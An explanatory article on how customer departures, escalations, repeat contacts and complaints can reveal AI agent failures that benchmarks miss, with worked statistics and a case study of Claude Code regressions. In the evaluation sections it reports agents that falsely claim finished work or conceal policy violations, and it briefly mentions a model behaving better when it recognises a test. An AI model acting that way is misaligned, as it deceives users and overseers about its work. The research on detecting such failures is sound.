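# Using Customer Abandonment and Complaints to Find AI Agent Failures That Evaluations Miss

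## What agent tests measure and what customer departures add

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps, using tools or acting on other systems. A customer-service agent, for example, looks up a booking, changes the flight and charges the card. Its builders usually test it before release with planned tests called evaluations, or evals. A benchmark is a standardised evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring rule. Once the agent is in use, customers' reactions become a second source of information, since customers can give up halfway, ask for a human, complain, or stop coming back.

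Suppose an airline buys such an agent. The traveller using the chat is the user, the airline is the customer organisation, and the company that built the agent is the provider. The agent passed its tests with a good score, but three months later more travellers than expected are closing the chat before their issue appears resolved, and by the end of the year the airline has switched the agent off. The agent may have been failing in ways that the tests missed. Or it may have worked well enough, with travellers leaving once they had the answer they needed and the airline dropping it to save money. How strongly the departures suggest that the agent failed depends partly on what the tests could have caught, so this section discusses the tests first.

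### What a benchmark fixes in advance

Much of the public evidence on customer-service agents comes from the benchmark τ-bench ("tau-bench") and its descendants. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates two businesses, a shop and an airline. The shop has a written policy and a database of 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, which the agent can read or change using fifteen tools. A second language model plays the customer, following a script that the agent never sees. A program then checks the result.

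One script casts the model as Mei Davis, who is in debt, sad and "very brief". She wants to return a water bottle and also exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she will take whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know both figures. The conversation can take any course. To pass, the agent must make exactly one change to the database, returning the bottle with the refund going to the right credit card, and its messages must contain 54.04 and 41.64. Yao and colleagues rewrote each script until they were certain that only one outcome was correct, so a simple comparison could replace a human grader.

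Passing once is a weak promise to a shop that handles thousands of returns. So they also ran each task repeatedly and reported pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that the agent succeeds on all of *k* attempts at the same task. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* trials, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

which is the share of all possible sets of *k* trials that contain nothing but successes, averaged over the tasks. It falls fast. An agent with a 90% chance on each independent attempt has only a 43% chance of getting through eight in a row. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed about 61% of the shop's tasks on a single attempt and about 25% on all eight. If every task had carried the same 61% chance, the second figure would have been around 2%, so the failures must have bunched: the model did some tasks nearly every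 time and others only when it got lucky.

The gap persists in models newer than GPT-4o. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times, and found that models that can do a task often don't succeed every time.

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the people behind 86 deployed systems during 2025. They report that 75% of teams used no formal benchmarks and relied on expert feedback or on comparing versions with live users. So when a company says its agent passed its tests, that can be much weaker evidence than a τ-bench score.

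### Four ways a failure escapes

Agent tests may use tasks and simulated customers that don't resemble real ones. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, reran τ-bench with 451 real people playing the customers. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with them, compared with up to 77.8% with a simulated customer. People wrote short messages 29% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o playing the customer. People also held back details that the simulators gave unprompted, and they got annoyed.

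*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated customers overstated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks but understated it on the hardest ones. It also found that the agent completed 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, a difference that testing with a single simulated customer would not reveal. *τ-Knowledge* (2026), however, reports that only 4 of 194 conversations contained a simulator error serious enough to stop a correct agent from finishing. These findings are compatible because a simulator can follow its script correctly and still be much easier to serve than a tired, distracted customer.

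Some of the tasks are wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, reports that invalid tasks remain even after revisions.

A test also covers only the version of the agent that existed when the test was run. An agent combines a model with instructions, tools, a database and a program that runs the whole loop, called the harness, and companies keep changing all of these. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models coped nearly as well as before when fields were renamed and data formats altered, but harmless rewordings of the request still caused problems for many of them. Replacing the model with a newer one can also do harm. Pan and colleagues describe teams that keep old models running because an upgrade broke workflows they had tuned to the earlier model's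 behavior.

Agent tests also leave some conduct unscored. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could return the bottle without asking Mei Davis to confirm, which breaks the policy, and still pass. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, re-examined the τ-bench successes of three models and found that between 27% and 78% of them concealed a violation, such as a misstated policy or a claim to have done something the agent had not done. An AI judge, meaning a language model that grades another model's output, identified the violations at scale, and the researchers analysed 131 cases by hand. The exact percentages deserve some caution, but the gap in the scoring does not depend on them. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, grades 477 of its 507 tasks only on the final state of the company's systems and on side effects there,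 so an agent that takes the right actions but tells the user something false may still pass. A model that recognised a test could also behave better during it than afterwards.

Some effects take months to appear. An agent can get worse as the business around it changes, and users can slowly learn to distrust it or rely on it too much. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 84 papers on evaluation and found that 5% measured anything over time. The more recent *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), where the task is to build a working customer-service agent, also ends evaluation when the builder submits the agent. Customer departures can add the most here, because a customer who leaves after eight months has used the agent over a period that no benchmark covers. But prices, rivals and budgets can also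 change in eight months, so the agent may not be why the customer left.

### Passing the benchmark and failing the customer's queries

*Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a benchmark score with a real workload in text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a database query. Coding agents had to train and deliver a text-to-SQL system for a customer, with requirements modelled on a four-month project that a human engineer had completed at a large enterprise.

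The delivered system had to score at least 60% accuracy on Spider, a public benchmark; produce no more than 10 rejected queries on 100 production questions obtained from the customer; and respond to nine in ten queries within 15 seconds. Four models each tried the job twice, once following a plan fixed in advance and once planning as they went.

| Model and workflow | Spider accuracy (%) | Production queries rejected (of 100) | Response time (s) | All three met |
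|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, frozen plan | 76.1 | 9 | 11.2 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, free | 72.6 | 10 | 16.2 | No |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, frozen plan | 55.9 | 5 | 14.8 | No |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, free | 71.6 | 6 | 12.6 | Yes |
| Grok 4.7, frozen plan | 63.6 | 16 | 15.9 | No |
| Grok 4.7, free | 75.8 | 13 | 9.2 | No |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, frozen plan | 56.8 | 11 | 14.5 | No |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, free | 67.5 | 23 | 3.0 | No |
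| Human engineer | 79.9 | 6 | 9.3 | Yes |

Six of the eight runs passed the Spider benchmark, but three of those then failed on the customer's own questions. The run with the worst Spider score produced the fewest rejected queries, one fewer than the human engineer's system. Liu and colleagues attribute the mismatch to differences in database structure, SQL dialect and how people phrase their questions, which is an example of the problem of unrepresentative test tasks.

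The software around the model, called the harness, also affected the result. GPT-5.6 Sol narrowly failed in one harness. In another, with the same budget and evaluator, its response time fell from 16.2 to 10.8 seconds, which was enough to pass.

This is one project at one company, and with only 100 questions, the difference between 10 rejections and 13 could easily be luck. The customer was simulated, and nobody measured departures. The study does show that a system can get a respectable benchmark score while producing queries that won't run on a real database. It did not test how users would respond to such a system.

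### Leaving and complaining

In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways people respond when a firm or an organisation lets them down. They can leave, which he called exit, or say what is wrong, which he called voice. Managers notice exit because it hurts, but they learn little from it, since people who are leaving seldom care about improving the place. They get the detail from complaints. The possibility of leaving gives complaints more weight, but it also makes them rarer, because many people who could have complained just leave.

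Both the users of an AI agent and the customer organisations that deploy it can leave (exit) or complain (voice). A user can close the chat or never open it again, or can leave a bad rating or an angry message. A customer organisation can shut the agent down or scale it back, which counts as a withdrawal, or call the provider and demand a fix. Asking for a human is partly exit and partly voice, since the user abandons the agent and tells the company so.

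The airline and its travellers may judge the agent differently. A traveller with a non-refundable ticket can abandon the chat but can't easily switch airlines, so the agent's provider may see a steady contract and steady traffic while the airline gets more phone calls. An airline can also drop an agent that travellers liked. Counts of lost accounts and abandoned chats are therefore evidence of different people's judgements. A single detailed complaint will often be more useful than either count for finding the actual fault.

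### Failures that users can and cannot see

Customer departures and complaints reveal little about faults that users never noticed. Both reliability failures and misbehaviour can be obvious or hidden. A reliability failure means that the agent doesn't do its task, or does it only some of the time. Misbehaviour means that the agent acts against its instructions, its published rules or the user's interests, for example by reporting work it has not done. Anyone can see the reliability failure when a chat freezes halfway through a booking, but a customer may not notice a refund of the wrong amount until the bank statement arrives, if at all.

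One difficult case is an agent that says it has finished a job when it hasn't. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls this "false success" and examines it on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench in which the simulated user also has tools (Barres, Dong and colleagues, *τ^2-Bench*, 2025). The benchmark's checker detects the false report by looking in the database, which a traveller can't do. Misbehaviour can even please the user. An airline has reason to object to a refund that its policy forbids, but the customer who receives it has no reason to complain.

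The best data on how often users show that something went wrong come from chatbots, not agents. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had an AI judge label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The judge found some failure in 63% of them, and in 79% of those cases the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. When Potts and Sudhof put a sample of the same questions to newer models, failures were much rarer, but most were still invisible. The most common type of invisible failure was the "walkaway", in which the user abruptly left the conversation without explanation. Potts and Sudhof think that failures often drove these users away, which is plausible, but a transcript can't show why someone left.

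The share of failures that are invisible also varies with how practised the users are. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) reports that 85.6% of the failures met by the least practised users were invisible, compared with 22.1% for the most practised, who push back and correct more. If agents follow the same pattern, complaints will over-represent experts, and a product for beginners can appear to fail less often than it does.

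### How much a departure is worth as evidence

A departure supports "the agent failed" only so far as departures are more probable after a failure than without one. Write *D* for the departure and *F* for the failure:

$$LR = \frac{P(D \mid F)}{P(D \mid \neg F)}$$

The likelihood ratio is the number by which to multiply the odds of failure after learning that a customer left. A ratio of 1 means the departure gives no evidence about whether the agent failed. Failures that users can't see push the ratio towards 1. Misbehaviour that users enjoy can push it below 1, so that a departure is mild evidence that this particular fault is absent.

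Suppose, using invented figures, that the airline's tests suggest its agent fails in one conversation out of 20. Travellers close the chat early in 40% of failed conversations and 20% of sound ones, a ratio of 2. Given an early exit, the odds of failure rise from 1:19 to 2:19, so about nine in ten abandoned chats had nothing wrong with them. If travellers left only 2% of sound conversations early, the ratio would be 20, and slightly more than half of the abandoned chats would be failures. The two cases differ only in how often travellers leave sound conversations early, which a company can't measure by looking only at its failures.

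Hardly anyone has published measured likelihoods for agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* notes that scientists in many fields broadly agree on their likelihoods, but that where they don't, how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis depends on who supplied the numbers. For now, this is the case for customer departures from agents. In the nearest thing to a measurement, Zhou and colleagues asked their 451 participants to rate the agent on eight qualities, including whether they would use it again. The ratings hardly differed between the conversations that τ-bench's checker passed and those it failed. These were stated intentions from paid role-players with no money at stake, and the checker makes mistakes. Still, if real customers behaved the same way, their departures would be almost no help in finding the failures this checker records. They might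 help in finding the failures it misses, since the participants judged a third of the passed conversations to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

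## Choosing and defining the signals to record

Before the airline can measure how often travellers leave after a failure, it has to decide what counts as leaving. Closing the window, asking for a person and typing the same question twice are all reactions to the agent. The airline can count these reactions only if it has defined each one precisely enough for software to find it in the telemetry, the automatic records of how people use a product.

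The table below goes from the smallest unit to the largest. A turn is one user message and everything the agent does in response. A session is one continuous visit, and an account is a customer organisation's contract with the provider. The time limits and the 40% threshold are examples that each company would have to adjust.

| Unit | Signal | Definition that software can apply | Failure it might show | Innocent event that looks the same |
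|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | Interruption | User stops the agent before it finishes its turn | Agent is doing something nobody asked for | User has seen enough to carry on alone |
| Turn | Correction | User's next message objects to the last step or undoes it | Agent misread the request | User adds a detail they forgot |
| Turn | Rephrasing | User sends nearly the same request again in one session | Agent gave no answer or a wrong one | User wants a second version to compare |
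| Session | Abandonment | No message from the user for 24 hours, no recorded resolution, no transfer to a human | User gave up | User got the answer |
| Session | Escalation | Case passes to a human; the log notes who started the transfer | Agent couldn't do the task | Company policy reserves the task for humans |
| Session | Repeat contact | Same user raises the same problem within seven days, in any channel | The first fix didn't hold | A similar request about a different booking |
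| User | Falling use | Weekly use drops below 40% of its earlier average | User has stopped trusting the agent | User is on holiday or has changed jobs |
| User | Return to manual work | A former user of the agent does the same kind of task without it | Checking the agent's work takes too long | The task is too small to be worth delegating |
| Account | Downgrade | Organisation moves to a cheaper plan or fewer licences | Staff have given up on the agent | Organisation has fewer staff |
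| Account | Cancellation | Organisation ends the contract early | A serious incident | A merger |
| Account | Non-renewal | Contract expires and no new one starts within 30 days | A year of poor results | Late paperwork |

The more often the innocent event happens, the closer the signal's likelihood ratio gets to 1.

### Interruptions, corrections and repeated requests

The richest public data on turns come from coding agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had chosen to publish their logs. Interruptions are easy to find because the logs show when a user stopped the agent partway. In one session, a developer asked for a change to a README file, the agent started running installation commands, and the developer stopped it and resent the request word for word.

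Messages sent after the agent finishes are harder to classify. Baumann and colleagues had an AI judge look for three kinds of pushback: corrections, where the user redirects the agent or supplies something it lacked; rejections, where the user refuses or undoes the work; and failure reports, where the user says the result is broken.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent was writing, and pushed back after about 46%. Much of this pushback was probably ordinary steering rather than a reaction to failure, since the AI judge gave 87.5% of all sessions in the dataset a success score of at least 50 out of 100. The timing of interruptions also suggests steering. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to leave its planning mode, an action that makes up only 0.1% of the total. In these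 turns, the user redirected the agent after it had settled on a plan but before it could change any code.

Experienced users also interrupt more. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's analysis of millions of interactions, in which new users of Claude Code interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%. The share of sessions in which users let the agent act without approving each step also rose with experience, from about 20% to more than 40%. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each action in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. People who disliked the agent may also have quit before becoming experienced, which would make the experienced group more favourable to it. Either way, a company that counted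 interruptions as failures would conclude that its agent worked worst for the users who trusted it most.

Users interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. But at least 19% of interruptions were not evidence of a fault, because the user had received enough help to go on alone (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%).

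Corrections need a similar check, because most follow-up messages in a long task are just the next instruction. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) built simulated users from recorded coding sessions, which required recording why each request came up when it did. A developer may ask for a test because the feature is now finished or because the agent's answer gave them a new idea, and neither request is a complaint. Their work suggests labeling a message as a correction if the user would have had no reason to send it had the agent not taken its last action.

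Repeated requests are a stronger signal. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (Ren and Ahn, 2026) reports figures from SharpInsight, a live Chinese-language business analysis agent that Ren and Ahn's own team runs. After a turn in which the agent failed to deliver a proper answer, the user's next message repeated the request 51.5% of the time, compared with 12.6% after a successful delivery, a likelihood ratio of about 4. But only 3.6% of turns were failures, so on these figures only about one in eight repeated requests followed a failure. Some of the other seven may also indicate problems, because users can repeat a question when the answer arrived on time but was wrong.

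Repeated requests were hard to detect. An AI judge agreed with 94% of the repeats that Ren and Ahn's rule flagged, but the rule found only 46% of the repeats that the judge found. On 60 public chatbot conversations, those figures fell to 75% and 21%. A company that uses a rule developed for another product could therefore miss about four in five repeats.

### When silence means success

A chat has no natural end, so a company has to decide when to count it as over. Search engines commonly close a session after 30 minutes without activity. Under that rule, if a traveller asks about a refund, takes a longer break for lunch and comes back to finish, the company records two sessions and counts the first as abandoned.

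Session abandonment means that a user ends an interaction without a recorded resolution. In satisfied abandonment, the user leaves because the need has been met. *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (Li, Huffman and Tokuda, 2009) pointed out that a web search with no click can be a success, though search engineers had until then treated it as a bad sign. For example, someone who types "1 USD in GBP" and sees the exchange rate at the top of the page has no reason to click.

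Li and colleagues at Google sampled 3,600 abandoned searches from the United States, Japan and China, counting a search as abandoned if the user didn't click or search again within 24 hours. They judged from the wording alone whether an ideal results page could have met the need. The share of searches where it could or might have ranged from 19% (on computers in Japan) to 55% (on phones in the United States). These are upper bounds on the share that were actually satisfied, because the page the user saw may have lacked the answer. For example, a results page could have given the taxi fare from LaGuardia airport to New York, but Google's page at the time didn't. The log doesn't distinguish that search from the one for the exchange rate.

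AI-written answers make the problem bigger. For *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), trained judges at Microsoft watched recordings of search sessions. They considered 53.2% of 1,895 abandoned searches successful and 6.5% of the searches with a click unsuccessful. The sample deliberately overrepresented difficult sessions, so neither figure is a rate for search in general.

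Hwang and colleagues then trained a model to tell the two kinds of abandonment apart. Signs of success included spending time on the results without scanning far down the page, and not rewording the search in a way that suggested a struggle. On abandoned searches, the model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) was 68%, compared with 50% for guessing and 45% for an older rule. Like the model, the judges had to infer success, since nobody asked the users. Some users who leave are neither satisfied nor dissatisfied. *Query Abandonment Prediction with Recurrent Neural Models of Mouse Cursor Movements* (2021) also lists interruptions and undirected searching among the reasons for abandonment.

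All of this evidence concerns search, where reading the page can be the whole task. An airline's agent has to change something, so the airline has a better way to check whether it succeeded. If a traveller asks to move a flight and then stops replying, the booking system shows whether the booking changed, and after departure the airline knows whether the traveller took the new flight.

Where no such record exists, the best substitute is often repeat contact, meaning that the user returns about the same problem within a set time. Ren and Ahn detected it by comparing successive requests. They split each request into overlapping pairs of characters and calculated the Jaccard similarity of the two sets of pairs, *A* and *B*:

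$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The score is the number of pairs that two requests share divided by the number that appear in either. A score of 0.6 or more counted as a redo. When a SharpInsight session ended in failure and the user came back, the next session was a redo in 38.6% of cases, compared with 6.4% after a session that ended well. The typical gap before returning was 9 minutes after a failure, compared with 18.2 hours after a session that ended well.

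The rule can also flag routine requests as signs of failure. In English, "sales report for June" and "sales report for July" share 17 of their 21 distinct character pairs, a score of 0.81, so a manager who asks for the same report every month would appear to be coming back about a failure every time.

Counting all returns would have been much worse. Users came back within seven days after 79.1% of failures and only 60.4% of successes, so a company that treated returns as a sign of loyalty would have concluded that failures increased it. With redos removed, the rates were 47.5% after failures and 55.7% after successes. That order looks more plausible, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, and Ren and Ahn point out that removing redos excludes exactly the returns that failures cause.

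Many sessions contain no evidence of whether the agent failed. At SharpInsight, 63.4% consisted of a single turn, which gave the user no chance to correct anything. When Potts and Sudhof excluded single-turn conversations from their chatbot data, the share of failures without an overt sign fell from 79% to 50%. Ren and Ahn recorded single-turn sessions as unknown unless the user came back later, which happened after 71.5% of them.

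Coding agents allow a stricter definition of abandonment. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) counts a session that has run into trouble as abandoned only if an AI judge considers it failed and nobody wrote any code. By that measure, novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions, while other users abandoned 5–7%. Anthropic could not see what users did afterwards, so a novice who later solved the problem elsewhere still counts as having abandoned the session.

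Some logs leave out abandoned sessions. The tool behind SWE-chat publishes a log only when the developer saves some work to the project, so a session may be missing if the developer threw away all of its output. The average success score in the SWE-chat data was 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculated that the true average would be 65.9 if missing abandoned sessions made up 10% of all sessions and each deserved a zero, and 51.2 if they made up 30%.

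### Who asked for the human?

Escalation is the transfer of a case from the agent to a human, and the user, a supervisor or the software can start it. A log that records only "transferred" doesn't separate transfers that suggest the agent failed from those that happen by design. If a traveller types "let me talk to someone" after three wrong answers, the airline has fairly good evidence of a failure, but a transfer is expected when a refund is large enough to need a manager's signature.

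Keyword searches can misidentify requests for a human. Ren and Ahn's software searched SharpInsight's logs for 人工, which Chinese users type when they want a human. The same two characters begin 人工智能, "artificial intelligence", and 87% of the matches came from people writing about AI.

How a provider defines success can affect which failures its metrics reveal. The software company Intercom publishes a resolution rate for its customer-service agent, Fin, that includes two kinds of success. A confirmed resolution requires a positive reply, such as "that helped". An assumed resolution requires only that the customer neither asked for a human nor answered negatively, so someone who gives up without saying so can count as a success. The rate also excludes conversations in which Fin never became involved, for example because the customer asked for a human before asking a question.

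Suppose the airline has 1,000 conversations, 200 travellers demand a human straight away, and the agent resolves 600 of the other 800, for a resolution rate of 75%. Fin also has an automation rate, which is the resolution rate multiplied by the share of conversations in which the agent took part. Here it is 60%. If the agent's reputation got worse and 400 travellers refused to deal with it, the resolution rate could stay at 75% while the automation rate fell to 45%.

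These definitions also determine what customers pay. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a thread on Intercom's forum, a customer objected to paying for conversations that a human colleague had stepped in to finish. Intercom replied that it charges when the user gets an answer and doesn't ask for more help, even if a colleague replies afterwards. In a later thread, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), the writer's understanding is that reopening the same conversation cancels a resolution, but a customer who phones instead may not be counted at all. The table's definition of repeat contact therefore includes every channel.

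### The same failures by turn, session and user

The SharpInsight data covered 8,537 turns, 4,393 sessions and 1,136 users after Ren and Ahn removed the 16.1% of turns that came from a test account or from clicks on suggested prompts. The same failures affected 3.6% of turns (about 307), 5.6% of sessions (about 246) and 10.3% of users (about 117).

A company could honestly report any of these three percentages. An engineer looking for a broken component would want the rate per turn. The 10.3% is more useful for explaining why people leave, because it counts people. Session rates need particular care because longer sessions have more chances to go wrong. Failures occurred in 3.4% of single-turn sessions, compared with 16.7% of sessions with five or more turns. If users start bringing longer tasks to an agent, its failure rate per session can rise without the agent getting any worse.

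The choice of unit also affects how often a test reports a change that isn't real. Ren and Ahn randomly split their users in half 4,000 times and compared the halves on seven measures. Both halves used the same agent, so any significant difference was a false alarm. When they treated every turn as independent evidence, 98% of the splits produced at least one false alarm. Turns from the same person tend to resemble each other, and a few heavy users can move a rate by themselves. A test that grouped turns by user, with recalibrated thresholds, cut the false alarms to 4.5%.

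But the stricter test misses small changes. It would detect a rise of 3.2 percentage points in failed turns four times out of five, but repeated requests would have to rise by 18.1 points to be detected as often. With about a thousand users, repeated requests are therefore more useful for examining individual sessions than for detecting problems across the whole product.

### Falling use and the return to manual work

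Falling use means little for an airline's travellers, since someone who flies twice a year can't show much of a decline. It is more informative for employees who have an agent at work, but the common measures are crude. Microsoft counts someone as an active user of its Copilot assistant after a single intentional action in 28 days (Young, 2026, *Adoption Telemetry*), so an employee who goes from using it every hour to once a month still counts as active.

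Microsoft also publishes a finer scale with five tiers, from non-user to power user, based on use over the past twelve weeks. A habitual user has used Copilot in at least nine of those weeks, and a power user also averages fifteen or more actions a week. The tiers can show that someone has dropped from power user to novice, but not why.

Young's proposal, adoption telemetry, tries to locate where a team has got stuck. It has five stages:

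- **Notice:** the person has access but hasn't used the agent.
- **Attempt:** they have used it at least once.
- **Navigate:** they have used it in at least three different weeks.
- **Transform:** they have used it in at least six weeks, at least 60% of their sessions are long enough to suggest work in several steps, and at least 55% of their tasks succeed.
- **Embed:** they meet all those conditions and have used it in at least 90% of the weeks since they started.

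Unlike a usage count, this includes a list of everyone who has access, so people who never tried the agent are counted. It also measures task success, so that frequent use of an agent that keeps failing isn't counted as adoption, and it links each point where users get stuck to a different response. In Young's simulations, two teams had the same distribution across the stages and the same overall score of 49.9, but one completed 69.6% of its tasks in short, shallow sessions while the other attempted longer work and succeeded 34.5% of the time. Young would redesign the first team's workflow and coach the second team. A reliability engineer might instead suspect that the agent is causing the second team's failures, and telemetry alone isn't enough to determine who is right.

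Nobody has yet shown that the thresholds work on real people. Young tested them on six invented teams of 167 users each, one healthy and five with a built-in problem, and the software identified every problem correctly. But Young developed the problems and thresholds together, and says the test shows only that the software can separate the patterns it was designed to separate.

Declining use can be a good sign. An employee who has set up an agent to run every night has less reason to open it, and Young concedes that this would wrongly count as decay under the five stages. The proposed remedy is to record the outcome of each piece of work: the agent finished it without review, a human accepted it, a human overrode it, it went to a human by design, or somebody abandoned it halfway. Overrides are the closest of these to a return to manual work, but they are hard to log because software has to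 link a person's later action to the agent's earlier output, and many systems don't record that link.

Code is an exception, since developers' tools record every line. Baumann and colleagues found that 59.4% of the code agents wrote ended up in the developers' saved work. Agents rewrote the rest, or developers changed or discarded it. To see whether developers were reusing deleted code elsewhere in a different form, the researchers checked 100 deletions by hand. In 92 of them, nothing similar reappeared. Deleted code isn't necessarily faulty, though, since a developer may ask for three designs and plan to keep only one.

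### Accounts and retention curves

Account signals are the easiest to count but the slowest to arrive. If the airline signs a one-year contract in January and the agent starts failing in February, the provider's renewal figures may not reflect the failures until the following January. The airline might also switch the agent off in March and keep paying for it, so a provider should record each account's use as well as its contract status.

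Churn is the share of users or accounts that stop using a product in a given period, and retention is the share that stay. A retention curve plots the share remaining against the time since they started. The curve is harder to draw when the provider has observed accounts for different lengths of time. Some accounts joined only last month, and others drop out of view because, for example, a reseller takes over their billing. Statisticians call these accounts censored, meaning that the provider knows only that they had not left by a certain date.

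The Kaplan-Meier estimate makes use of censored accounts for as long as they are visible. For each period *i*, let *n* be the number of accounts under observation at the start and *d* the number that leave. The estimated share surviving to time *t* is

$$\hat{S}(t) = \prod_{i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Suppose a provider starts with 1,000 accounts. In the first month 80 leave, so 92% survive. At the end of that month another 20 drop out of observation, which leaves 900. In the second month 45 of the 900 leave, so 95% survive. The estimated two-month survival rate is 0.92 × 0.95 = 0.874, or 87.4%.

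The figure would be 85.5% if all 20 missing accounts had left and 87.5% if they had all stayed. The Kaplan-Meier estimate falls between the two because it applies the departure rate of the visible accounts to the missing ones, so it counts one of the 20 as having left in the second month and 19 as having stayed.

For AI agents, that assumption is often doubtful. Ren and Ahn argue that users who encounter failures and say nothing are the first to leave, so the missing outcomes are likely to be worse than the visible ones. With 20 missing accounts, this hardly affects the estimate. But suppose the provider had lost track of 200 accounts, and 36 of the remaining 720 had left in the second month. The estimate would still be 87.4%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 68.4% to 88.4%. Before relying on that curve, the provider would need to find out why it lost track of the 200.

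## Checking whether user reactions reveal failures that tests missed

Even carefully defined signals may not rise when an agent fails. To check whether they do, a company needs separate evidence of failure, such as a bug that engineers later found in the code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026), one of the fullest public accounts of this kind, links weeks of complaints about its coding agent to three specific mistakes. Anthropic released no figures on how many people left, so the evidence covers only complaints.

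### Three mistakes in Claude Code

Soon after a change in early March 2026, developers began complaining that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Users later complained that it was forgetful, repeated itself and used up subscribers' allowances too quickly. Anthropic traced the problems to three changes in the harness. None of these changes affected programs that call the model directly through Anthropic's API.

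| Change | In force | What Anthropic's checks showed before release | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly lower quality, much less waiting on most tasks | Less thorough work |
| Deletion of old reasoning after an idle hour, which a bug repeated on every later turn | 26 March to 10 April | Code reviews, automated tests and staff use found nothing | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
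| Instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and usually at most 100 in a final answer | 16 to 20 April | Several weeks of testing found no regression | Worse code |

Reasoning effort sets how much the model thinks before it acts. More thinking generally gives better results, but it takes longer and uses more of the subscriber's allowance. When Anthropic brought Opus 4.6 to Claude Code in February, it set the effort to high, and some users complained that the agent thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. Anthropic's first mistake was to lower the default in response to these complaints, and different complaints followed.

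The second mistake was a programming error. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning with every new request, so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic caches recent requests to avoid processing them again, but it clears the cache after a period of inactivity. A developer who returns to a session after an hour therefore has to pay for the whole conversation to be processed again. To reduce that cost, Anthropic decided to remove the old reasoning once, when the developer returned, but a bug removed it again on every later turn. The agent kept editing files with less and less record of its reasons. Each deletion also prevented Anthropic from reusing the cache, which it thinks is why users' allowances ran out early.

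The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic's engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. They describe idle sessions as a corner case, but one developer used them heavily. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post about Anthropic's account, Willison (2026) counted 11 such sessions open at once and estimated spending more time prompting in them than in recently started ones.

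The third mistake came with the release of Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. Anthropic added the word limits to the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each request, and removed them four days later.

### Why the complaints looked like noise

Anthropic started investigating the reports in early March but at first had trouble distinguishing them from normal variation in user feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of the agent reproduced the problems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* points out that many employees were using different builds from the public one.

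The overlap between the changes made the problem harder to identify from user reports. In the first days of April, a developer who had manually set the effort to high and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing. One who used the default effort would have found the agent less thorough, and one who returned to a session after a long break would have found it forgetful. Together, their reports would have described an agent that sometimes performed badly in various ways, as every coding agent does.

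Ordinary business decisions also led to complaints. On 26 March, the day the caching bug went out, Anthropic announced that subscribers would use up their session limits faster at peak hours. VentureBeat reported that the company expected about 7% of users to hit limits they would not have hit before. A count of complaints about limits would have shown a single increase with at least two causes, the bug and the deliberate change to limits.

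Anthropic says it was able to find the causes because of reports that users sent through the agent's feedback command and specific examples posted online that engineers could reproduce. An engineer can rerun an example and change one thing at a time until the problem disappears, which isn't possible with only a rise in the number of unhappy users.

Complaints led Anthropic to the problem with the word limits less directly. The limits were in force for only four days, so most of the complaints can't have been about them. Anthropic found the problem because earlier complaints had already led it to remove lines from the system prompt one at a time and measure the effect of each.

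### Anthropic could have tested for these faults

That later check used a broader set of evaluations than Anthropic had run before release. One of them showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so an evaluation could detect the fault. One evaluation out of many could show a drop by chance, but that is less likely when the drop appears in two models.

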